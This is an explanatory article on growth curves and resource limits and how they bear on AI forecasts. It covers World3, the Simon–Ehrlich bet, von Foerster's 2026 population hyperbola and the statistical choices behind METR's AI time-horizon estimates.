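# How growth models and resource limits shape forecasts of AI

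## Growth curves, ceilings and bottlenecks

A growth model is a rule for how fast a quantity increases, given its present size, the date or the inputs that feed it. Demographers, epidemiologists and economists use such rules to project populations, outbreaks and incomes. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) use them to extend a measured trend, such as the computing power used to train AI systems, and estimate when it will pass a level they care about. They have to choose a curve that they expect to continue and decide what, if anything, will stop it, such as a law of physics, an exhausted supply or a shortage of money. People who start from the same data but choose differently can forecast dates that are decades apart.

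### The curves

Linear growth adds the same amount each period. The formula is x(t) = x₀ + at, where x₀ is the starting size and a is the amount added per period. Each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, because there is twice as much to add.

Exponential growth adds the same percentage in every period, so the amount added grows with the quantity. The quantity follows x(t) = x₀·e^(kt), where k is the fractional growth rate, and always takes the same time to double, T = ln 2 / k. *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* (Bartlett, 1978) estimates the doubling time in years by dividing 70 by the percentage growth per year. At 5% a year, a quantity doubles in 14 years and quadruples in 28.

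Superexponential growth is any growth in which each doubling takes less time than the last. Some superexponential curves stay finite at every date, such as one whose growth rate rises by a fixed amount each year, but hyperbolic curves reach infinity at a finite date. If the first doubling takes T years and each later one takes a fixed fraction q of the time before it, infinitely many doublings fit into S = T/(1 − q) years. The quantity then follows x(t) = x₀ / (1 − t/S)^p, where p = ln 2 / ln(1/q), and becomes infinite at date S. In the textbook hyperbola, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so p = 1. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the formula must stop applying by date S, but it doesn't show how much earlier that happens.

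The logistic curve, also called a sigmoid or S-curve, describes growth toward a ceiling K. The quantity x grows at a proportional rate of k(1 − x/K), which yields x(t) = K / (1 + (K/x₀ − 1)·e^(−kt)). At 1% of the ceiling, x still grows at 99% of its unhindered rate k, and its plot looks exponential. At half the ceiling, the rate has fallen by half. Yearly additions peak at this inflection point and then shrink, and x can no longer double.

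Growth can also slow without any ceiling. If each doubling takes longer than the last, growth is subexponential, but the growing quantity still eventually passes every level.

### A 1,000-fold increase

Take an invented quantity that has to grow 1,000-fold, which is about ten doublings, and suppose that the first doubling takes a year.

| Growth model | Years to reach 1,000 times the start |
|---|---|
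| Linear | 999 |
| Each doubling 10% longer than the last | 15.9 |
| Exponential (constant doublings) | 10.0 |
| Each doubling 10% shorter than the last | 6.5 |
| Textbook hyperbola (each doubling half as long) | 2.0 |
| Logistic, ceiling at 1,000,000 times the start | 10.0 |
| Logistic, ceiling at 10,000 times | 10.1 |
| Logistic, ceiling at 2,000 times | 11.0 |
| Logistic, ceiling at 1,100 times | 13.4 |
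| Logistic, ceiling at 500 times | never |

Small changes in doubling time matter little at first but add up over many doublings. Suppose the first doubling takes one year, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the same time, or 10% more. Three doublings then take 2.7, 3.0 or 3.3 years, while twenty take 8.8, 20 or 57 years. The further ahead a forecast looks, the more it depends on a parameter that is hard to estimate from a short record. If doubling times keep shortening by 10%, the quantity also becomes infinite at year 10, when steady exponential growth would have reached about 1,000 times the starting value.

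In the logistic rows, by contrast, lowering the ceiling from a million to ten thousand delays the arrival by about eight weeks, and a ceiling at twice the threshold delays it by one year. The delay grows sharply only when the ceiling is almost at the threshold, and growth never reaches the threshold if the ceiling is at or below it. The fact that growth must end somewhere therefore has almost no bearing on a forecast. Forecasters need a reason to place the ceiling below the threshold if they expect a plateau before it, or well above the threshold if they dismiss that possibility.

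### Stocks and flows

The ceiling on growth is often a resource. In *Thinking in Systems*, Donella Meadows separates stock-limited resources from flow-limited ones. Oil in the ground is stock-limited. All of it is there at once, so people can extract it as fast as their equipment allows, but the faster they extract it, the sooner it runs out. Sunlight is flow-limited because it keeps arriving indefinitely, but only a limited amount arrives each year.

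For a stock under growing use, Bartlett derives the time to exhaustion as (1/k)·ln(kR/r₀ + 1), where k is the growth rate of use, R the size of the stock and r₀ current yearly use. A stock that would last 200 years at constant use lasts 48 years if use grows by 5% a year. Doubling the stock extends that to 61 years, and doubling it again to 74. Because the time grows only logarithmically with the stock, Bartlett concludes that a reliable estimate of the date does not require an accurate estimate of the stock. The logistic rows support the same conclusion.

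Bartlett assumes that use climbs steadily until the last ton and then drops to zero, which no industry would do. Meadows runs a more realistic simulation of an oil company that reinvests its profits, with each barrel harder to extract than the one before. Her company also begins with 200 years' supply. Extraction peaks after about 40 years, and by year 50 the equipment costs more than the company earns, so the oil that is most expensive to extract stays in the ground. Each doubling of the deposit delays the peak by only about 14 years, which is one doubling time at 5% growth. The timing is very similar in the two calculations, although extraction ends differently.

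A flow can be used forever, but only at a limited rate. In Meadows's simulated fishery, use can approach that rate smoothly, as in the upper half of a logistic curve. Falling catches cut profits, investment slows, and the fleet settles at a size that the fish can support. But when she gives the boats slightly better technology, the catch swings above and below the sustainable level, and with better technology still, both the fish and the industry collapse. The outcome depends on how quickly scarcity slows investment and on how far the fish population can fall before it stops recovering. A logistic forecast therefore assumes both that growth has a ceiling and that it will level off smoothly there.

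### Ceilings and bottlenecks

A hard ceiling is a limit that no amount of spending can raise, such as the amount of sunlight that strikes the Earth. A bottleneck is a scarce input that holds back output while the other inputs keep growing, and money, time or a substitute can ease it. A shortage of power stations is a bottleneck because people can build more.

Whether a limit is a ceiling or a bottleneck depends on the question. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the airspeed record as a run of three or four engine technologies, each of which improved until it reached its limit and a better one replaced it. The limit on propellers was a ceiling for propeller aircraft but only a bottleneck for airspeed as a whole. Growth can also stop below what physics allows. According to the essay, the record stopped at about 3,500 km/h because the last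 engine type had reached its limit and nobody had enough economic reason to develop a successor.

How much a bottleneck limits output depends on how well other inputs can replace the scarce one. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which users shift the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Suppose output depends equally on two inputs, following the standard constant-elasticity formula, and one input grows 1,000-fold while the other stays fixed. Output rises about 266-fold if the elasticity is 2, and 32-fold if it is 1. If the elasticity is 0.5, output not quite doubles, and adding more of the plentiful input can never take it past double. Whenever the elasticity is below 1, the scarce input sets a ceiling on output, and that ceiling rises in proportion to the amount of the scarce input.

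### What AI forecasts measure

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. Better algorithms achieve the same result with fewer operations, so forecasters also track effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. The growth rates of the two factors add together. If training compute doubled every six months and algorithmic efficiency doubled every twelve, effective compute would double every four months. If the supply of chips then stopped growing, effective compute would still double every twelve months, provided that algorithmic progress did not also need more chips.

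How much a bottleneck slows progress depends on how easily other inputs can substitute for the scarce one. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation of AI progress by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, treats the computing power available for experiments as a bottleneck in AI research, so automating more of the coding helps less and less. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* also adjusts its estimates of AI-driven software progress for compute bottlenecks.

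Compute is an input to AI systems, and the most widely used measure of what those systems can do is the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it may need only minutes to do them. A researcher writing in January 2026 for METR, the organization that developed the measure, cautions that it does not show how long an AI can work on its own, and that horizons differ between kinds of work by orders of magnitude. For instance, horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

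One argument for expecting time horizons to eventually grow superexponentially is that an AI that outperformed people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth would never reach. The AI Futures Project finds this persuasive but calls the matter confusing, and lets users of its model choose exponential or even subexponential growth. According to the METR researcher, the setting that makes successive doublings easier or harder, the same adjustment as the 10% in the table above, can move the model's date for the first automated coder (an AI that can do all of an AI developer's coding work) between 2028 and 2050.

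### Why early data cannot locate the ceiling

Forecasts depend heavily on the position of a nearby ceiling, but fitting a logistic curve to the data so far is a poor way to estimate it. The ceiling, K, enters the formula only through the term x/K, which is close to zero while the quantity x is small compared with K. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* describes the task as estimating the strength of a damping term that may be invisible in the initial data.

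In the invented example, the quantity after five years is 32.0 times its starting value with no ceiling, 31.6 times with a ceiling of 2,000 and 30.4 times with a ceiling of 500. The curve with a ceiling of 500 never reaches the threshold, yet halfway to the due date it is only 5% below the unlimited one. According to the METR researcher, the error bars on AI time horizons have historically been a factor of about two in each direction, which is too wide to reveal a 5% gap. No amount of early data can separate a logistic curve's ceiling from its midpoint, because doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint one doubling time later leaves the early part of the curve almost unchanged.

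In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, Cook tested whether standard software could recover a curve's ceiling from artificial data. He drew 16 random points from part of a curve whose true ceiling was 1 and added a little noise. When the points came only from the early part, below 12% of the ceiling, the software found no answer. This was partly because the noise was large relative to such small values. But the software also failed when the points extended to the midpoint, and adding more points did not help. When the data extended to 88% of the ceiling, the fits succeeded, with estimates from 0.83 to 1.70 over repeated runs. At 95%, where the plateau was already visible, the estimates ranged from 0.90 to 1.18.

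*Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports the same asymmetry with formal confidence regions. Data from the early and middle part of a logistic curve left the ceiling extremely uncertain, but gave tighter estimates of the growth rate and starting size than the same number of points spread over the whole curve. An early record is therefore a good guide to the current doubling time but a poor guide to the level at which growth stops.

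Anders Sandberg and colleagues, in *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021), find that logistic curves often fit past data impressively but predict the future poorly unless the data run from before the inflection point to after it. The ceiling of a logistic curve is always twice its level at the inflection point, so a forecaster who wrongly takes a few low readings as a sign that growth is at that point now will put the ceiling at twice the current level. If the quantity keeps growing, the forecaster can repeat the mistake at every higher level.

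Information about a ceiling therefore has to come from outside the series. An epidemiologist knows roughly how many people an infection can still reach without inferring it from the first weeks of cases. For AI, the counterpart would be an estimate of chips, power, money and training data. Where nobody understands the process well enough for that, Astral Codex Ten proposes falling back on Lindy's law, which says to expect a trend to last about as long again as it has already lasted. Dating the current era of AI scaling from 2019, the essay estimates a further seven years, with a 22% chance that the trend breaks within two. The estimate depends on the starting year, which the essay calls somewhat arbitrary, and it covers only how long the trend will last, not what level the quantity will have reached when it breaks.

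## How earlier forecasts of limits and runaway growth turned out

Forecasters have tried before to estimate a ceiling on growth from knowledge of the world rather than from the early part of a growth curve. The best-known attempt is *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens wrote for the Club of Rome, an international group concerned about the long-term effects of growth. *The Limits to Growth* used a computer model of the world economy with finite resources, and in most runs growth ended in collapse before 2100. Other forecasts erred in opposite directions. In 1960 three researchers fitted world population with a curve that had no ceiling, and in 2009 energy analysts expected solar power to grow far more slowly than it did.

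### World3 and its standard run

The team's model, World3, tracks population, industrial capital, food production, pollution and a stock of nonrenewable resources. Industry builds machines that produce more output, and people have children who later have children of their own. These two loops drive growth, while others limit it. As industry uses up the resource stock, the remainder becomes harder to extract, so extraction takes a rising share of capital. In simplified form, output equals capital × (1 − the share of capital used for extraction). If that share rises from 5% to 50%, the same capital produces about half as much. That leaves less for investment, and capital wears out faster than industry replaces it. Pollution also accumulates and, after a delay, harms harvests and health.

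The standard run assumes that people carry on much as they did before 1970. In the version the team published in 1974, food and industrial output per person peak around 2015. Population reaches six billion in 2000, peaks at seven billion in 2030 and then falls because death rates rise. The model overshoots its limits, like the fishing fleet in Meadows's simulation, because scarcity and pollution take effect only after people have built more factories and had more children.

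Nobody knew the true size of the resource stock, so the team also ran the model with twice as much. In that run, industry grew for longer and reached a higher peak, but the added pollution cut harvests and raised death rates. Collapse still came, though later and because of pollution rather than resource depletion. When resource use grows exponentially, doubling the stock delays depletion only briefly, and because World3 contains several limits, relaxing one leaves the others in place.

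The book's tables of known reserves show how risky it is to treat such stocks as fixed. Reserves are only the deposits that companies have found and can extract profitably at current prices, so exploration, better equipment and higher prices all add to them. By the book's figures, petroleum would last 31 years at constant use, 20 years if use grew by 3.9% a year, and 50 years with the same growth and five times the known reserves. Counted from 1972, the last two periods ended in 1992 and 2022, yet the world extracts far more oil today than it did in 1972. Defenders of the book reply that these figures were never offered as predictions, and World3 itself pooled all minerals and fuels into a single stock.

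### What economists thought was missing

Economists objected mainly to what the model left out. Robert Solow argued that as a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, which leads users to conserve it, recycle it or switch to something else. World3 had no such price mechanism. In 1973 William Nordhaus examined its predecessor, World2, and found that changing the assumptions about population, technical progress or substitution produced very different results. Allen Kneese and a colleague from the research institute Resources for the Future told the US Congress that The Limits to Growth had slanted its case by letting population, capital and pollution grow exponentially while the technologies for stretching resources and controlling pollution improved only in occasional steps, if at all.

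Julian Simon, an economist at the University of Illinois and later Maryland, went furthest, arguing that what counts as a resource changes over time. From the 1500s, Europeans worried about running out of timber for ships, until shipbuilders turned to iron and then steel. Simon thought copper would never run out because rising prices would lead people to find new deposits, recycle more and eventually switch to a better substitute.

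The dispute is partly about how easily other inputs can replace natural resources (the elasticity of substitution), and partly about whether technology improves faster than the remaining ore gets worse. World3 represents substitution poorly because it combines all minerals into a single resource stock. Any mineral can freely replace any other, which is unrealistic, but nothing else can replace the stock as a whole. The energy scholar Vaclav Smil complained that the model lumped oil, which has many substitutes, together with phosphate rock, which has none but exists in immense deposits.

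Simon's argument is stronger for metals than for pollution, because nobody pays to use the atmosphere unless a government charges them. Kneese and his colleague made this exception, naming carbon dioxide emissions as a possible source of firm long-term limits. The MIT team complained that critics at the University of Sussex had offered no alternative model of how growth and resources interact.

### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

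In 1980 Simon bet Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who wrote *The Population Bomb* (1968), that raw materials would not become more expensive. Ehrlich chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and they put $200 on each metal. Simon would pay the difference if the inflation-adjusted price of the basket rose between September 1980 and September 1990, and Ehrlich would pay it if the price fell.

World population grew by a fifth over the decade, but the metals became cheaper after inflation. Cato Unbound's *Resources Are More Abundant Than Ever, and People Are the Reason* (2021) reports that the basket cost $1,003.93 at the end, almost the same as at the start, while general prices had risen by 57.4%. Its real price had therefore fallen by 36%. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, roughly the difference between the basket's actual cost and its cost had it kept pace with inflation.

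Timing helped Simon win his bet with Ehrlich. Tin and tungsten prices fell by more than 60%, but nickel and chromium prices would have shown a rise if the bet had ended a year earlier, according to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025). Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski reran the bet for all 99 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008 in *Luck or skill?* (2010), and Ehrlich won 61.6% of them. The actual decade was among Ehrlich's 15 worst, and 1998 to 2008 would have been his best. If war years are left out and the record is extended to 2019, Simon wins 69.9% of the time. In a single long bet starting in 1900, Simon would have been ahead for the first 99 years, but by 2024 only copper and nickel were cheaper than at the start, according to Kirchner's *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*.

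Ten years of metal prices reflect wars, recessions and mining booms as much as scarcity, so the result is weak evidence for or against either man's theory. Production quantities are better evidence. According to Our World in Data, the world now produces 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel each year as in 1900, while prices have fluctuated around a fairly steady level. This supports Simon on metals but does not refute World3, because the standard run has output per person rising until about 2015 and would not have predicted a resource crisis by 1990.

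### World3 against later data

Several researchers have compared the model with what happened. Graham Turner, of Australia's national science agency, found in 2008 that data for 1970 to 2000 closely matched the standard run. Gaya Herrington reached a similar conclusion in 2020 using newer data on ten indicators, including fertility, industrial output and pollution. Her data best matched two runs. One started with twice the original resource stock and ended in collapse. The other assumed rapid technical progress and ended in a milder decline.

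These comparisons support the model's account of how the world grew. They provide much less evidence about how growth ends, because runs with very different endings look alike during the growth phase, just as logistic curves with different ceilings do.

In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted World3's parameters to fit data up to 2022. The model still projected collapse, with most variables peaking higher and a few years later. The new data are therefore compatible with collapse, but the team kept World3's fixed limits and delayed responses, which tend to produce overshoot. A model with prices and steady technical progress might fit the same data and project continued growth.

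The original dates have also begun to pass. Food and industrial output per person have continued to rise since 2015. World population passed seven billion in 2011, although in the 1974 run it peaked at that level in 2030. The authors had warned that their runs were predictions "only in the most limited sense of the word". A delay of some decades would leave their main argument intact, but it would matter a great deal to anyone who needs a date.

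### A population curve that reaches infinity in 2026

Ordinary population models, such as the logistic curve, assume that crowding slows growth. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) assumed instead that the human growth rate rises with population, because people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population should be better at overcoming hazards. They set the growth rate at a₀·N^(1/k), where N is the population and a₀ and k are constants. The population then follows the hyperbola N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, where K is another constant, and becomes infinite at date t₀.

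They fitted this formula to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and obtained N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99. The formula reaches infinity on 13 November 2026, with a margin of 5.5 years either way. Because the exponent is almost 1, each doubling takes about half the time remaining before that date. The estimates deviated from the curve by only about 7%. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

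The table compares the fitted curve with actual mid-year population.

| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual (billions) | Yearly growth that the curve requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 3.8% |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 6.0% |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 15.5% |

Von Foerster's formula predicted world population well for three decades. It beat most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s, according to the historian Alan MacEachern, whose view is reported in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster*. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that the population was still above the formula's prediction in 1994, halfway to the date. It then fell below the prediction and has stayed there. The world now has about 8.3 billion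 people, according to the Slovenian news report *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, a number the formula predicted for 2004.

The growth rate showed much earlier that the formula was failing. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen points out that it peaked in the early 1960s, within a few years of the paper's publication. In the 1980s the population grew by about 1.9% a year, while the formula required 2.1% at the start of the decade and 2.7% at the end. The total population still matched the curve only because it had previously been slightly above it.

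Even without those data, basic biology limited how long the forecast could hold. The highest national birth rates on record are around 50 per 1,000 people a year, so a population can hardly grow by more than 5% a year even if nobody dies. The formula implied faster growth than that from about 2007, so it had to fail by then at the latest. The margin of 5.5 years did not reflect this limit, because such a margin measures how precisely the data fix the curve's parameters, assuming the curve continues to apply.

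The formula also fails when run backward. It puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, although astronomers of the time thought the universe was only about 24 billion years old. Von Foerster and colleagues made this calculation themselves and noted that their assumption about communication loses its meaning so far back, but they did not examine as closely whether the assumption would hold for the next 66 years.

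The old trend in population growth did not hold, because the link between prosperity and family size changed. *1960* (Alexander, 2019) attributes the trend to a loop in which more people produced more technology, and better technology supported more people. For most of history, extra food and better hygiene kept more children alive. But as Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains, parents had fewer children once more of them survived, especially as contraception and city life spread. Technology continued to advance, but it no longer sped up population growth. The latest United Nations projection is that the population will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

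It is unclear how seriously the authors meant the date. The date was von Foerster's 115th birthday, and *Time* magazine reported soon after publication that he was using the equation to dramatize the danger of rapid population growth. The paper called for halving the birth rate through measures such as heavy taxes on families with more than two children. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), and it fell even in countries where governments put no such pressure on families.

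The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, finds nothing wrong with the mathematics but thinks the mistake was to treat a temporary demographic pattern as a permanent law. Alexander suggests that AI could restore the loop by turning money into researchers without needing more people. Long-run models of world output formalize this idea.

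### Growth that forecasters expected to slow

The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, underestimated the growth of solar power by assuming it would slow down. In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the agency projected 244 gigawatts for 2030. The world passed that level in 2016. The projection implied that capacity would double roughly every six years, but it had been doubling about every two. Also in 2009, Greenpeace, the environmental campaign group, projected 921 gigawatts for 2030, which was also too low, as capacity had reached about 1,400 gigawatts by the end of 2023.

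Solar panels get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them, and cheaper panels attract more buyers. A projection that leaves out this loop will show growth slowing as soon as existing subsidies lose their effect. The agency has a partial excuse, because it bases its main scenarios on policies that governments have adopted or announced and so could not count later support.

A logistic fit can produce the same error. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis, who has fitted many logistic curves, applied one to internet adoption and concluded that it would level off at around 72% of the population. He presented the figure as notional and acknowledged that new data could change it. About 92% of Americans now use the internet. Adoption does have a ceiling, since it cannot exceed 100%, but the fit placed it far too low.

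### *Making AI Inevitable*

The internet example comes from *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a historical study of long-range predictions about AI. It distinguishes "transformationalists", who expect AI to match human abilities soon and remake society, from skeptics, who doubt it. Strong transformationalists consider this outcome inevitable, while weak ones consider it likely. Weak skeptics accept long-range forecasting but dispute the transformationalists' curve, while strong skeptics doubt that anyone can usefully forecast so far ahead.

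The argument for runaway technological growth predates computers. In 1904, the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction, and he later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. The inventor Ray Kurzweil concedes that each technology follows an S-curve, but argues that overall growth stays exponential as new technologies succeed old ones. Modis replies that this overall growth is itself the middle of a larger S-curve. Kurzweil answers that they disagree only about when growth will level off, which neither man's data can settle.

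Surveys of experts may have the same problem. Nick Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's extrapolations in *Superintelligence* (2014) and relied on polls of AI researchers instead. But Fisher and Severini suspect that many respondents based their predicted dates on the same extrapolations. In the more recent poll, only 31% of those invited replied, and about 68% of respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organized.

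The study reduces the future of technology to a race between innovations and bottlenecks. Progress stagnates if bottlenecks multiply faster, accelerates if innovations do, and is steady if the two keep pace. For the pessimistic case, Fisher and Severini cite an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity halves about every 13 years. Even at that rate, progress stays constant if research effort doubles over the same period, so the outcome also depends on how fast the supply of researchers, human or artificial, can grow.

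Fisher and Severini conclude that these disagreements are mostly philosophical and that no scientific proof can settle them. Their conclusion is persuasive for claims about the whole history of technology, but too strong for an individual trend. Census figures showed in the 1970s and 1980s that population growth was no longer accelerating, and the public could see that solar panel prices were falling while projections still showed demand growing slowly. In both cases, forecasters could have checked the mechanism behind the trend well before the trend itself became clear.

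Fisher and Severini also warn that a forecast can help bring about what it predicts. Von Foerster and his colleagues published their date in the hope that people would act to prevent it. But companies and governments that believe human-level AI is inevitable have an incentive to speed it up, because each wants to get there first. Fisher and Severini argue that if such AI becomes inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was.

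## Fitting a curve to AI capability data

Much of the argument about the pace of AI relies on the time horizons that METR has published since March 2025. The record is short and noisy, and its newest points are near the limit of what METR's tests can measure. Analysts have fitted exponential, hyperbolic and S-shaped curves to it. Which curve appears to fit best depends partly on how they count errors, and the doubling time depends heavily on the year they start from.

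### From task results to a doubling time

METR starts with a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score as passed or failed. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. If METR has no successful human attempt at a task, a researcher estimates its length. Each AI model then attempts every task several times.

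For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With β at 0.6, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a tenth as long as its horizon and 20% of the time on tasks ten times as long. This logistic curve describes one model's results across tasks of different lengths, so it doesn't show whether progress levels off over the years.

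In the second step, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on a logarithmic scale represents exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time.

On tasks as long as its 50% horizon, a model succeeds about half the time overall, but its chance of success varies widely from task to task. METR looked at how GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

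### What the task suite can no longer measure

Current models can do most of the tasks in the version of the suite that METR introduced in January 2026. That version has 228 tasks, and 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more. METR measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. No task is longer than 30 hours. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, with a measurement of 16 hours or more and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

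Even below that level, the estimates depend heavily on statistical choices. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR then reran the fit, counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The estimated horizon fell to nine hours, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

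A steep curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make it fit the data poorly, and the fitting procedure produces a shallower curve instead. With no very long tasks to constrain the other end, the shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which lengthens the estimated horizon. Until March 2026, METR's software also penalized steep slopes, which had the same effect. Removing the penalty cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

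Other reasonable choices also lower the estimate for Opus 4.6:

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Adjustment for errors in task lengths | about 7 hours 40 minutes |

The shared slope is arguably the better method, because it made the best predictions about groups of tasks that METR had left out of the fit. The private-task result depends on very few tasks. Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor on a handful of public machine-learning problems, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

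The adjustment for task lengths is the least certain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR could not rule out a correction anywhere from zero to 60%. It considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these statistical choices.

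In November 2026 METR published results from a harder set of tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports on public models' abilities in work relevant to AI research, and its full title adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes tasks far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

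### The effect of the starting year

METR's doubling time depends strongly on which models it includes. The January 2026 data give 196 days for models released since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. The table shows each rate applied to a starting horizon of 12 hours, roughly that of Opus 4.6. From there, a working month of 167 hours is 3.8 doublings away, and a working year of 2,000 hours is 7.4.

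| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time to a working month | Time to a working year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 1.4 years | 2.6 years |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 0.9 years | 1.8 years |

Counted from February 2026, the month-long horizon would arrive in early 2028, in mid-2027 or around the beginning of 2027.

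Fitting the curve to a long window uses more data but requires assuming that the same process drove progress throughout. A short window better reflects recent conditions, but it includes so few models that one unusual release can tilt the line. Even when the fit uses the models released since 2023, the 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days.

One explanation for the faster recent growth is reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January data, estimates growth at about tenfold a year now, up from threefold before 2024. It forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on compute. If this explanation is right, the trend has a bend in it, and neither the long-run rate nor the recent one is a safe guide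 to the next few years. Someone who expects superexponential growth would instead read the same data as showing doubling times that are still shrinking.

The choice of tasks also affects the slope. When METR revised its task suite in January, the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, dropped by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lowering the earlier estimates and raising the later ones made the line steeper, although the models had not changed.

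The time a task takes people may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. It found that among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours.

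This could exaggerate growth in 2023 and 2024, when the leading models were crossing that range, but it cannot explain all of the recent rapid growth. METR's estimates rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 that November, doubling about every four months, and both values lie above the flat stretch.

### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

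If every human time in the suite were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too. On a logarithmic scale, the line would move up without changing slope, so the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this by carrying the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed by up to a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

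The exception is an error that grows with task length. For example, if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, it would underestimate how long an ordinary professional needs to do them, and the line would be too shallow. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

In a near-term forecast, an error in the starting level can matter as much as an error in the slope. With a doubling time of 131 days, a forecast that starts at 12 hours reaches a working month in 1.4 years. Starting from the ends of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 changes that to 1.8 years (from 5.3 hours) or six months (from 66 hours). This range is about as wide as the one from the three windows. For a working year, the starting level still produces a spread of 1.3 years, but the spread from the choice of window grows to more than two years.

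In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, forecast the longest horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year, which required choosing both a level and a slope. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours. Because recent growth looked faster, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Weeks later, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) does not take the exact figure literally but concludes that her forecast was much too conservative.

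### A sigmoid that peaked too early

METR chose an exponential because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR rejects a logistic curve because it has seen no slowdown, and no one can locate a ceiling from early data alone.

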